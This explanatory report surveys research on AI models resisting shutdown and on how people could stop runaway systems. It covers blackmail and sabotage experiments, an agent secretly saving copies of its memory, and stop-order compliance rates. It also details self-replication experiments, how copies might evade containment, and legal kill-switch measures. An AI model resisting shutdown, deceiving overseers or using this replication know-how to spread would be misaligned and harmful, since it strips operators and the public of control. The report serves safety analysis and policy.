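The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, so loyalty among AIs is an unlikely explanation. Rogelberg reports that the original researchers had considered a more general aversion to harming others, possibly learned from human writing. The replication's results fit that explanation better.

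Stopping an AI system starts with noticing a problem, and firms increasingly use one AI system to monitor another. A monitor that withholds a bad report to protect a system it favours would leave people unaware that there is anything to stop.

### Whether newer models resist less

Blackmail rates have fallen in newer models from at least two developers. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers in scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder, under five sets of instructions from strict to permissive. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic had substantially reduced the behaviour in models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas cut the blackmail rate to zero. The conversations involved no tools or autonomous work, so the model seems to have learned something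 more general than how to pass that test.

A model can also have a rate of zero because it recognised the test. Anthropic's researchers tested for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal activity that represents awareness of being tested. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). That is far below Claude Opus 4's 96 per cent, so most of the improvement appears to be real. But the researchers could suppress only the signals they had identified, and the remaining awareness may have kept the rate down.

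A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In a simulation that did not involve shutdown, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the runs, the model remarked that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. A model that thinks it is playing a game may behave worse than it would in real work, so staged scenarios can overstate how often a model would misbehave as well as understate it.

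The same researchers describe a run in which an operator began shutting down a Gemini agent. The agent's instructions were to comply gracefully, but it saved copies of its memory without permission and concealed one of them. The researchers found this transcript by searching for failures, so it shows that the behaviour can happen, but not how often.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) designed a test that looks more like ordinary work. They took recordings of agents doing programming tasks, cut each one off partway through, inserted an order to stop and recorded what the model did next. The recordings came from 50 tasks in each of two standard benchmarks and 50 real sessions between developers and an agent. Using seven models, six kinds of order and ten points of interruption, they ran 63,000 tests. Outside judges found the tests based on real sessions harder to recognise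 as tests.

When the models could check a digital signature to confirm that an order to stop came from their operator, they failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, and 1.4 per cent in the real sessions. The rates were mostly higher in earlier trials, where the order arrived as unverifiable plain text. The researchers also hid false stop orders in files that the models read during their work, where the correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

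| Model | Did not stop, order verifiable | Did not stop, order not verifiable | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

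Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine shutdown orders when it could not verify them, but it also ignored nearly all the false ones. Once it could check the signature, it obeyed every order on this benchmark. The first rate alone would therefore be a misleading sign of serious resistance. The model's caution protects users from strangers who try to shut their agents down. The off-switch game assumed that the robot always knows who is giving the order, but a deployed agent often does not.

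Doubt about the source of an order does not explain every failure to comply. In the real sessions, about 61 per cent of these failures, or a little under 1 per cent of all tests, came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one order and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work. When another order warned Kimi K3 that it had nearly used up its computing budget and must stop, the model treated the order as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

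Some failures were less serious than the rates suggest. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses from the real sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. The tests also measured only whether a model obeyed a request to stop. A model that ignores the request has not disabled anything, and its operator could still end the process.

These results point to a fall in resistance among the leading American models, although no two of the studies used the same test. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, released in June and July 2026, failed to obey 0.3 per cent or less of verifiable orders on each of the three sets of tasks. Grok 4.6 did almost as well, whereas Grok 4 had ignored a plain instruction in 72 per cent of Palisade's trials. OpenAI's models changed less than the headline rates imply, because GPT-5 and o3 had already accepted nearly every shutdown in 2025 when the user's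 message told them to. Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model, is a clear exception to these low rates. The 2026 study, published in October, does not cover the newest models of that autumn.

### Reports from real use

Staged tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in practice. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, therefore looked for real cases of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users do not share. They identified 698 cases in 180,000 transcripts dating from October 2025 to March 2026.

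Few of the 698 cases are likely to concern shutdown. As Rogelberg describes it, the count includes any case in which a system acted against its user's intentions or behaved deceptively or covertly, so an agent that lied about having run a test would qualify. The total is therefore only a very loose upper limit on the number of shutdown resistance cases.

The figures also don't reliably measure how common scheming is. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the transcripts came from the social network X, where people tend to post conversations they find striking. The number of cases a month rose 4.9-fold over the period, which may reflect both worse behaviour and more people using agents and writing about them.

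METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller but examines each case more closely. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it did something that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. Perez's incident database likewise contains only two possible cases of resistance among 1,213.

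Public collections probably miss the milder kind of resistance. In the trials where Biyani and colleagues gave models no way to verify an order, the model silently carried on with its task in 77 per cent of the failures. A user who typed "stop" and saw this would probably blame a slow connection, try again and never report it. The collections are better evidence that dramatic resistance, involving threats or sabotage, was rare in everyday use up to early 2026.

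### Whether the motive matters

If the accounting firm's agent keeps deleting contracts after an order to stop, the firm loses the same files whether the agent misread the order, doubted it or wanted to survive. The office manager does not need to know the reason to limit the damage that evening. Critics who reply to every experiment that the model was only confused therefore do not address the operator's problem of limiting the damage.

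An agent's reason for resisting shutdown matters more afterward, when the firm decides what to change. An agent that doubted the order needs a way to verify it, and one that put its task first needs a clearer priority or better training. Neither fix would be dependable for an agent that valued its own survival, because it would have a reason to resist in situations no instruction covered and to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

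So far there is little evidence of that last motive. The DeepMind team's models accepted shutdown once their work was done. Biyani and colleagues sorted the reasons models gave for not stopping, and the common ones were that the order seemed suspicious, the task was important, or the work was nearly finished. These explanations may not reflect what caused the behaviour, and models gave no explanation in about half the failures on SWE-bench Verified.

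Some results suggest that self-preservation may play a role. Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation, and could change how often a model chose the harmful option by strengthening or weakening it. This shows that models have a usable representation of self-preservation, as one would expect of systems trained on human writing, but not that the representation guides an agent's behavior while it works. Gemini 3 Pro's greater resistance when a peer was present is harder to dismiss, since finishing the task does not obviously explain it.

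## When the order to stop does not end the activity

Suppose the accounting firm's agent obeys as soon as the office manager tells it to stop. Contracts may still disappear because a second agent has taken over half the folders, or because the first one left copies of itself on other machines. If the fault lies in the model, it may also cause harm wherever other people are running the same model. Only the agent that copies itself is doing anything to avoid being stopped. In the other two cases, the order stops one agent while others keep running.

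### Models that other people keep running

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, it could still have closed its own service in June 2026, but anyone who had downloaded them could have kept running the model. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot patch weaknesses in copies it does not host. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, explains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and disable any separate monitoring.

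This matters more the better the downloadable models are. In July 2026 AISI reported that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays this small, a government that forces a company to withdraw a closed model with dangerous hacking skills may gain only about half a year before people can download something similar.

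The usual ways to stop an AI system still work on each copy of a downloaded model. A cloud company can close a customer's account, and police can seize a computer. But someone has to find the copy first, and nobody keeps a list of who has downloaded a model and what they have done with it.

### Tasks spread over several agents

If the agent that took over half the accounting firm's folders belongs to an outside document service, the office manager may be unable to stop it. Even when one company runs the whole system, the order in which people stop its parts can matter. Engineers often run a supervising program that restarts any other program that fails. If someone stops one of those programs before stopping the supervising program, a new copy will start a few seconds later.

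Perez proposes a legal duty to keep the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it. That would help only if people could also tell which sites were involved. In July 2026 Hugging Face cut off the agents attacking it, but they kept attacking OpenAI's own systems for days.

Accidents of this kind are easier to handle than a system that works against its operators. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University recommends circuit breakers for them, because cutting the links between the agents should end the harmful activity. If the circuit breaker fails, it should leave the agents disconnected. The agents should then restart in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check that the fault is gone.

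### What a self-copying system would need

A system that keeps copies of itself running needs its weights and computers that can run them. It also needs the money and accounts to rent those computers or the skill to break into them. It needs persistence too, which is the ability to keep access to a machine while the owner restarts it, updates it or looks for intruders.

AISI measures the skills a model would need to copy itself with RepliBench, a set of 20 simplified tests. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install working copies on new machines and to keep their access. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would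 not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. AISI had not seen any model try spontaneously.

RepliBench scores each skill separately, so a model could do well on most of the skills and still fail to combine them. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered a request. The table shows how often two models reached each stage, excluding runs in which they refused the task.

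| What the system needs | Qwen3.6-27B, copying itself | Claude Opus 4.6, copying a Qwen model | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a computer | 58% | 97% | Finding suitable servers and getting past real defences |
| The weights in place | 56% | 97% | Whether a closed model could obtain its own weights |
| A working copy | 33% | 81% | Doing this on machines set up for other work |
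| Money or accounts | Not tested | Not tested | Passing real identity and payment checks |
| Persistence | Not tested | Not tested | Surviving attempts to remove the copy |

Success rates rose rapidly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, against 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 nine months later. OpenAI's models went from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. These rates leave out refusals, which were common in some models. Counting a refusal as a failure, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72 per cent of runs, Qwen3.6-27B in 27 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 15 per cent. These lower figures better describe what the models did when asked, but a determined user can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so the higher figures are a better guide to what that user could get from it.

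Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so the 81 per cent is its rate for installing a Qwen model instead. Any further copying would depend on that weaker model. Among the models that copied themselves, Qwen3.6-27B had the highest rate, at 33 per cent.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt on a machine in Canada and spread to prepared servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This single success shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would work. In laboratory trials with a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps.

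A real system could try again after a failure. The number of copies grows if each one makes, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removes it:

attempts per copy × chance of success > 1

At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy has to try about three suitable servers on average, and at 6 per cent about 17. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so time would probably not be the main constraint. Air and colleagues think the hardest part would be finding vulnerable servers with the right processors. The experiment avoided this problem by giving the model its target's address. The targets also lacked firewalls and intrusion detection, and contained passwords that real websites rarely expose.

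Outside experts were cautious for similar reasons. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small computer worm. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and moving a file that size through a monitored network is likely to attract attention. The transfer would attract less attention at an AI company, where staff move such files every day. Watkins was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Criminal use changes who is to blame but makes the copies no easier to stop, and a criminal could restart them after defenders had removed every one.

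### Whether a dispersed system could be starved

One reassuring argument is that people could stop a runaway system by switching off the limited number of data centres that supply the computing power its copies need. This is a good argument about the largest models. Watkins considers it infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself, because it needs so much hardware. If such a system did escape, investigators would have relatively few places to search, and the operators there could cut the power.

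The argument is much weaker for small models. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues expect models of its size to fit on high-end consumer graphics cards. Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at even cheaper machines in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They reported that a model with 9 billion parameters, a third as many as Qwen3.6-27B, got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tested. Their examples of possible hosts include smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the separate steps of copying themselves but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to complete the whole sequence in simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same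 rate.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics dispute how much the experiments show, objecting that they were simplified and that the model in charge ran on other machines. If the model did run elsewhere, cutting it off would have ended the experiment, and the argument about starvation would still have applied.

Zhou and Freeman also expect such copies to spread slowly, perhaps doubling every few days. If the number of copies doubled every three days and nobody intervened, 100 copies would become about 100,000 in a month. To reduce the number, defenders would have to remove more than half of them every three days. The slow spread would give defenders some time to organise a response, but there would be no central point where they could carry it out.

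Shutting down data centres would therefore probably stop a dispersed system's most capable copies but leave the small ones. That would still help a lot, because a model that fits on a television box can do much less than one that fills a data centre. But it might not end the activity, because a large system could leave a smaller model running in its place, much as Opus 4.6 installed Qwen. A stored copy also needs no computing power until something restarts it.

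### Plans for an emergency

Governments have done little to prepare for such a case. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It concludes that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. It recommends that developers write escalation plans and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and keep better track of computing resources. These measures would shorten the early steps of stopping a system but would do less about copies that had already spread.

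In a separate RAND exercise, participants playing senior members of the US National Security Council responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, they needed above all to know who or what was behind the attack. A government that mistakes a runaway program for a foreign attack may retaliate against another country when it needs that country's help to find the program's copies.

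Gruetzemacher's framework is more specific about what to switch off. It sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they interrupt.

| Class | Measures | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, or shutting down at most one data centre | Mostly limited to the users of those systems |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres or cloud regions, cutting networks, and disabling robots | Lost communications and, if this lasts for days, severe disruption to supplies |
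| 2 | Emergency shutdown of electricity and industrial production | Failing life-support equipment and disrupted medicine, food and water, possibly for billions of people |

Under the framework, authorities should use a class of measures only when the incident is about as damaging as the measures would be. If they count only the damage already done, they will act too late against a system that is still spreading, although a smaller shutdown might have been enough earlier. The rule works better if they count expected damage, but that is much harder to estimate.

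Gruetzemacher sees serious difficulties with the stronger measures. Class 1 works only if the system depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach, but the system may have spread to consumer devices. Class 2 requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, which people may not be able to reach quickly. The framework does not cover detection. No country could contain a widely spread system alone without violating the sovereignty of others.

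Even after successful containment, dormant copies of a system can restart if authorities restore power and networks before removing every copy, and the danger then returns to roughly its earlier level. The surest remedy would be to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage has come close to threatening human survival.

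### Last-resort technical options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It considers only a system that threatens people on a catastrophic scale, and excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, each producing an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can damage electronics. But a strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings also provide protection. Metal walls without windows reduce the field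 to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded targets.

The pulse could cause enormous damage to electricity grids and communications. Hospitals would have to rely on their generators, if those still worked. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vermeer doubts the option is viable, because nobody can know how much equipment a pulse would disable until someone sets one off, and the damage might harm people more than it hinders the AI.

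Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread or coordinate, but no single organisation can do it. The United States has some influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. If all 12 went offline, most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could still use the numerical addresses directly. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and the main groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. Private cables and satellites would carry some of the remaining traffic.

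An internet shutdown would also interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the industrial systems that run power stations and waterworks. Existing copies of the AI system would keep running on their machines, and the people trying to remove them would have to coordinate without the internet. Vermeer considers a shutdown technically very difficult and unlikely to be complete.

The remaining option is to send other AI programs after the copies. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the copies need. Another would hunt for copies and delete them. Either could in principle reach any machine that the rogue system had reached, with much less damage to power and communications than a pulse or a shutdown. But digital vermin would also slow down the machines they occupied, which could include hospital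 computers. A hunting program might be too weak if its makers restricted it, and might escape their control if they did not. Its main advantage is that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have only the computing power it managed to find.

Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two options, although nobody has yet shown that they would. The study concludes that existing tools probably cannot deal with an AI that has spread around the world, so governments should put most of their effort into preventing such a spread and planning with other countries beforehand. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed the study, thinks the programs are worth considering for containment but would be more useful afterwards, for removing the remaining copies, because they cannot immediately cut off a system's power or network access.

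### Controls built in beforehand

Some of these difficulties would be smaller if engineers built a way to stop the system into the equipment. Some researchers have proposed AI chips that need a licence to keep running. The issuer would send a new licence at regular intervals, and each chip would check the licence's digital signature before continuing. To stop a chip, the issuer would let its licence run out. Nobody would have to find the copy running on it or get a message to that copy, and a data-centre operator who refused to cooperate could not keep the chip running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes the same principle for autonomous robots, with a check in the hardware that software cannot override.

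The protection would be partial for years, because chips already in use lack the mechanism and manufacturers in every major chip-making country would have to adopt it. Smart ovens and television boxes would probably remain outside the scheme. Licensing would therefore work best on the large models that people could already stop by cutting the power to a few data centres. It would add the most protection where the operator was unwilling to cut the power or did not know what was running.

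Requiring chips to renew a licence to keep running would be expensive and open to abuse. Manufacturers would have to protect the mechanism from tampering for the life of the chip, and customers would need a reliable supply of licences. A clerical mistake could disable a hospital's diagnostic system, and an internet shutdown could disable every licensed chip that renewed online. Whoever issued the licences could switch off a competitor or another country's data centres. Someone who stole the key used to sign licences could keep a rogue system running. Sharing the key among several countries would make abuse harder, but any country whose approval was necessary could then block a renewal.

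For electricity, Gruetzemacher proposes physical shutdown controls that no one can bypass over a network, with two people needed to authorise a restart. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that both these controls and the check for robots need much more technical work, and that there is no obvious organisation to run such a programme.

Other preparations would make a shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher prioritizes food supplies, medicines and backup power, and Perez calls for fallbacks that do not depend on AI. Leaders may be more willing to disconnect a region if its hospitals can keep working. Gruetzemacher also hopes that a credible threat of shutdown would deter an AI from trying to take control, but this works only on a system that plans ahead and believes the threat. The case for stockpiling food and medicine is stronger because these supplies would be just as useful after a storm or an ordinary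 cyberattack.

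## Who may order a stop, and what makes them hesitate

Every measure in an emergency plan depends on someone deciding to use it. At the accounting firm, the trainee who sees contracts vanish may not be allowed to touch the server. The office manager is allowed to, but may not want to lose a night's work over a possible false alarm. Perez divides such decisions into four questions: what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The last two questions are separate because a trainee who saw the files disappear still cannot prompt a stop if the firm acts only on reports from its software supplier.

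### From the escalator to the AI agent

The answers are simple for some machines and complicated for others. This table condenses a comparison that Perez makes.

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people interrupt? | The whole machine, at once | The process, in a fixed order of steps | One part at a time, while other parts may keep running |
| Who may do it? | Anyone present | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Developer, customer and hosting company, each for its own part |
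| On what evidence? | A hazard anyone can see | Readings that cross a limit set in advance | Mostly the company's own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Everyone's | That of certified experts and officials | Each party knows a part, and the law has no means of combining them |

Any rider could have stopped the escalator in Somerville by pressing a button, but none did. Two riders briefly pulled at the trapped man before moving on, so at least some people saw the danger and were willing to help. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes. After the man died, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders that the buttons stop the escalator. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July 2026, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. The contrast suggests that people are more likely to stop a machine if they have thought about doing so beforehand, though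 two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked.

Trained professionals hesitate too. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of such cases, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so pilots learn from experience that carrying on works. An operator who has watched an agent recover from a dozen odd episodes may likewise learn to let it keep running.

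A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in balance, and suddenly cutting the power at the wrong moment may cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Engineers therefore decide the order of a shutdown in advance and install automatic systems that carry it out when a reading crosses a limit. An AI agent that moves databases may also need a shutdown procedure planned in advance.

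At plants, the person who sees a danger may not be the person allowed to act on it. American federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators", while other workers have only the right to refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge order one. A similar rule at the accounting firm would give the trainee a recognised way to raise the alarm without giving every employee the administrator's password.

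Even the right person with the right readings can misjudge them. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms went off, but the operators blamed a familiar fault. The cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue.

### What the law provides

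Perez surveyed forty AI laws, technical standards and company policies from several countries and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Three of those seven cover stopping a running system: the EU AI Act, an older Korean statute and Vietnam's AI law. The other four mainly let someone suspend a service or end a customer's right to use it. The survey leaves out laws on activities where AI is now used, such as driving, so it understates what authorities can do. For example, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis after one of the taxis dragged a pedestrian.

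| Provision | Who may or must act | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | When that person decides to interrupt it | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using the system | When it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk | Postponed to the same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | When it finds a measure against a general-purpose model necessary | Enforceable since August 2026 |
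| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | When people's lives or bodies are in imminent danger | In force |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers, providers and government agencies | After a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Under conditions it states in advance | Vetoed in September 2024 |

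Article 14 of the EU AI Act provides for a "stop" button in systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so it would probably not cover the accounting firm's agent. The maker must design the system so that the person overseeing it can bring it "to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state or give any public authority the power to press the button.

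Article 26(5) places a duty on the deployer, the organisation using the system. A bank that has reason to think its credit-scoring system presents a risk must suspend its own use and inform the maker and the authorities. Other banks can keep using the same system. The bank also depends on the maker for most of what it knows about the system, including the instructions that define normal use. Neither article applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

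The European Commission can already require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern whether a company may offer a model, so the Commission can cut off customers' access to a hosted model but cannot stop downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

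The Commission may soon test these rules on OpenAI, over its attack on Hugging Face, and on Anthropic, which has disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, which *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes as the first test of enforcement. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

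The Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the Act does not cover the incidents, the Commission has power over a model once a company sells it but little power over the tests in which both companies' agents escaped.

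Korea's law has the advantage that an agency can act on its own view of the danger instead of the company's. Anyone the agency asks to carry out an emergency shutdown must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency might order a shutdown that no one can carry out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every central agency holds it and no organisation coordinates them. Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities more completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

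The United States has no AI law that lets an official halt a running system, so the government used export controls against Fable 5. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and every derivative they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The state's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report serious incidents. Developers must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but neither law specifies what that authority should do next.

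On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A ruling in their favour could prevent new models but would not by itself switch off those already in use.

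### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack by its agents. In early October, Perez listed the bill as being before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity.

A draft of the bill dated 13 July covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident", in proportion to its seriousness. Such incidents include:

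- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitor
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

A company could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records so investigators could find out what had gone wrong.

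*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the draft bill is narrower, because the Secretary would first have to determine that an incident had occurred. An order could still come before a catastrophe if a system had already interfered with a shutdown, but it would come too late for fast financial damage. At its average rate of loss, Knight Capital's faulty software passed $100 million in losses after about ten minutes, then ran for another 35. Officials could hardly have investigated, consulted two other departments and issued an order in that time.

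The draft also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill, yet the agents responsible were taking part in a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the draft doesn't settle the point. As in Europe, the law might therefore be weakest during testing, where the best-known escapes have happened.

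### The cost of stopping wrongly

Anyone who can stop a system can also stop it when they shouldn't. An escalator's emergency stop halts it immediately, which can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The English train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

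Much larger losses followed a government order in 2010, when the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded. A federal judge blocked the order because the department had treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced it with another order that had the same effect. Perez cites research that puts the losses at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and a fall of about 71 per cent in deepwater permits. These figures are hard to interpret because a disaster of that size would probably have slowed drilling even without an order.

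The judge's objection would be weaker against an order to withdraw an AI model. Oil rigs differ in equipment and crew, while every customer of a hosted model may be using the same weights. A flaw in those weights is likely to affect many customers, although the possible harm to each depends on the accounts and tools they have connected. A fault in one customer's harness is more like a fault on one rig, and gives less reason to stop everyone else.

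Aviation regulators accept that they may have to act before they know the cause of an accident. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the United States on 13 March, all before the investigation had finished. The American regulator later specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez finds nothing comparable in AI law. A stop without conditions for ending it is harder to order because nobody can estimate its cost.

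A simple calculation shows how cost affects the decision. Let *p* be the probability that a system is really at fault, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping. On average, stopping is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose the accounting firm's agent could do another $20,000 of damage overnight, and stopping it would cost $400 in lost work. The office manager should stop it if she thinks there is more than a 2 per cent chance that it is at fault. A year later, the agent also handles payroll and invoices, and a stop would cost $8,000. If the possible damage is still $20,000, she should now wait until the chance exceeds 40 per cent, even though the switch works as well as before. Gathering the extra evidence takes time, and the agent may be deleting files meanwhile. If its wider access also increases the possible damage,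 the threshold rises less, or even falls.

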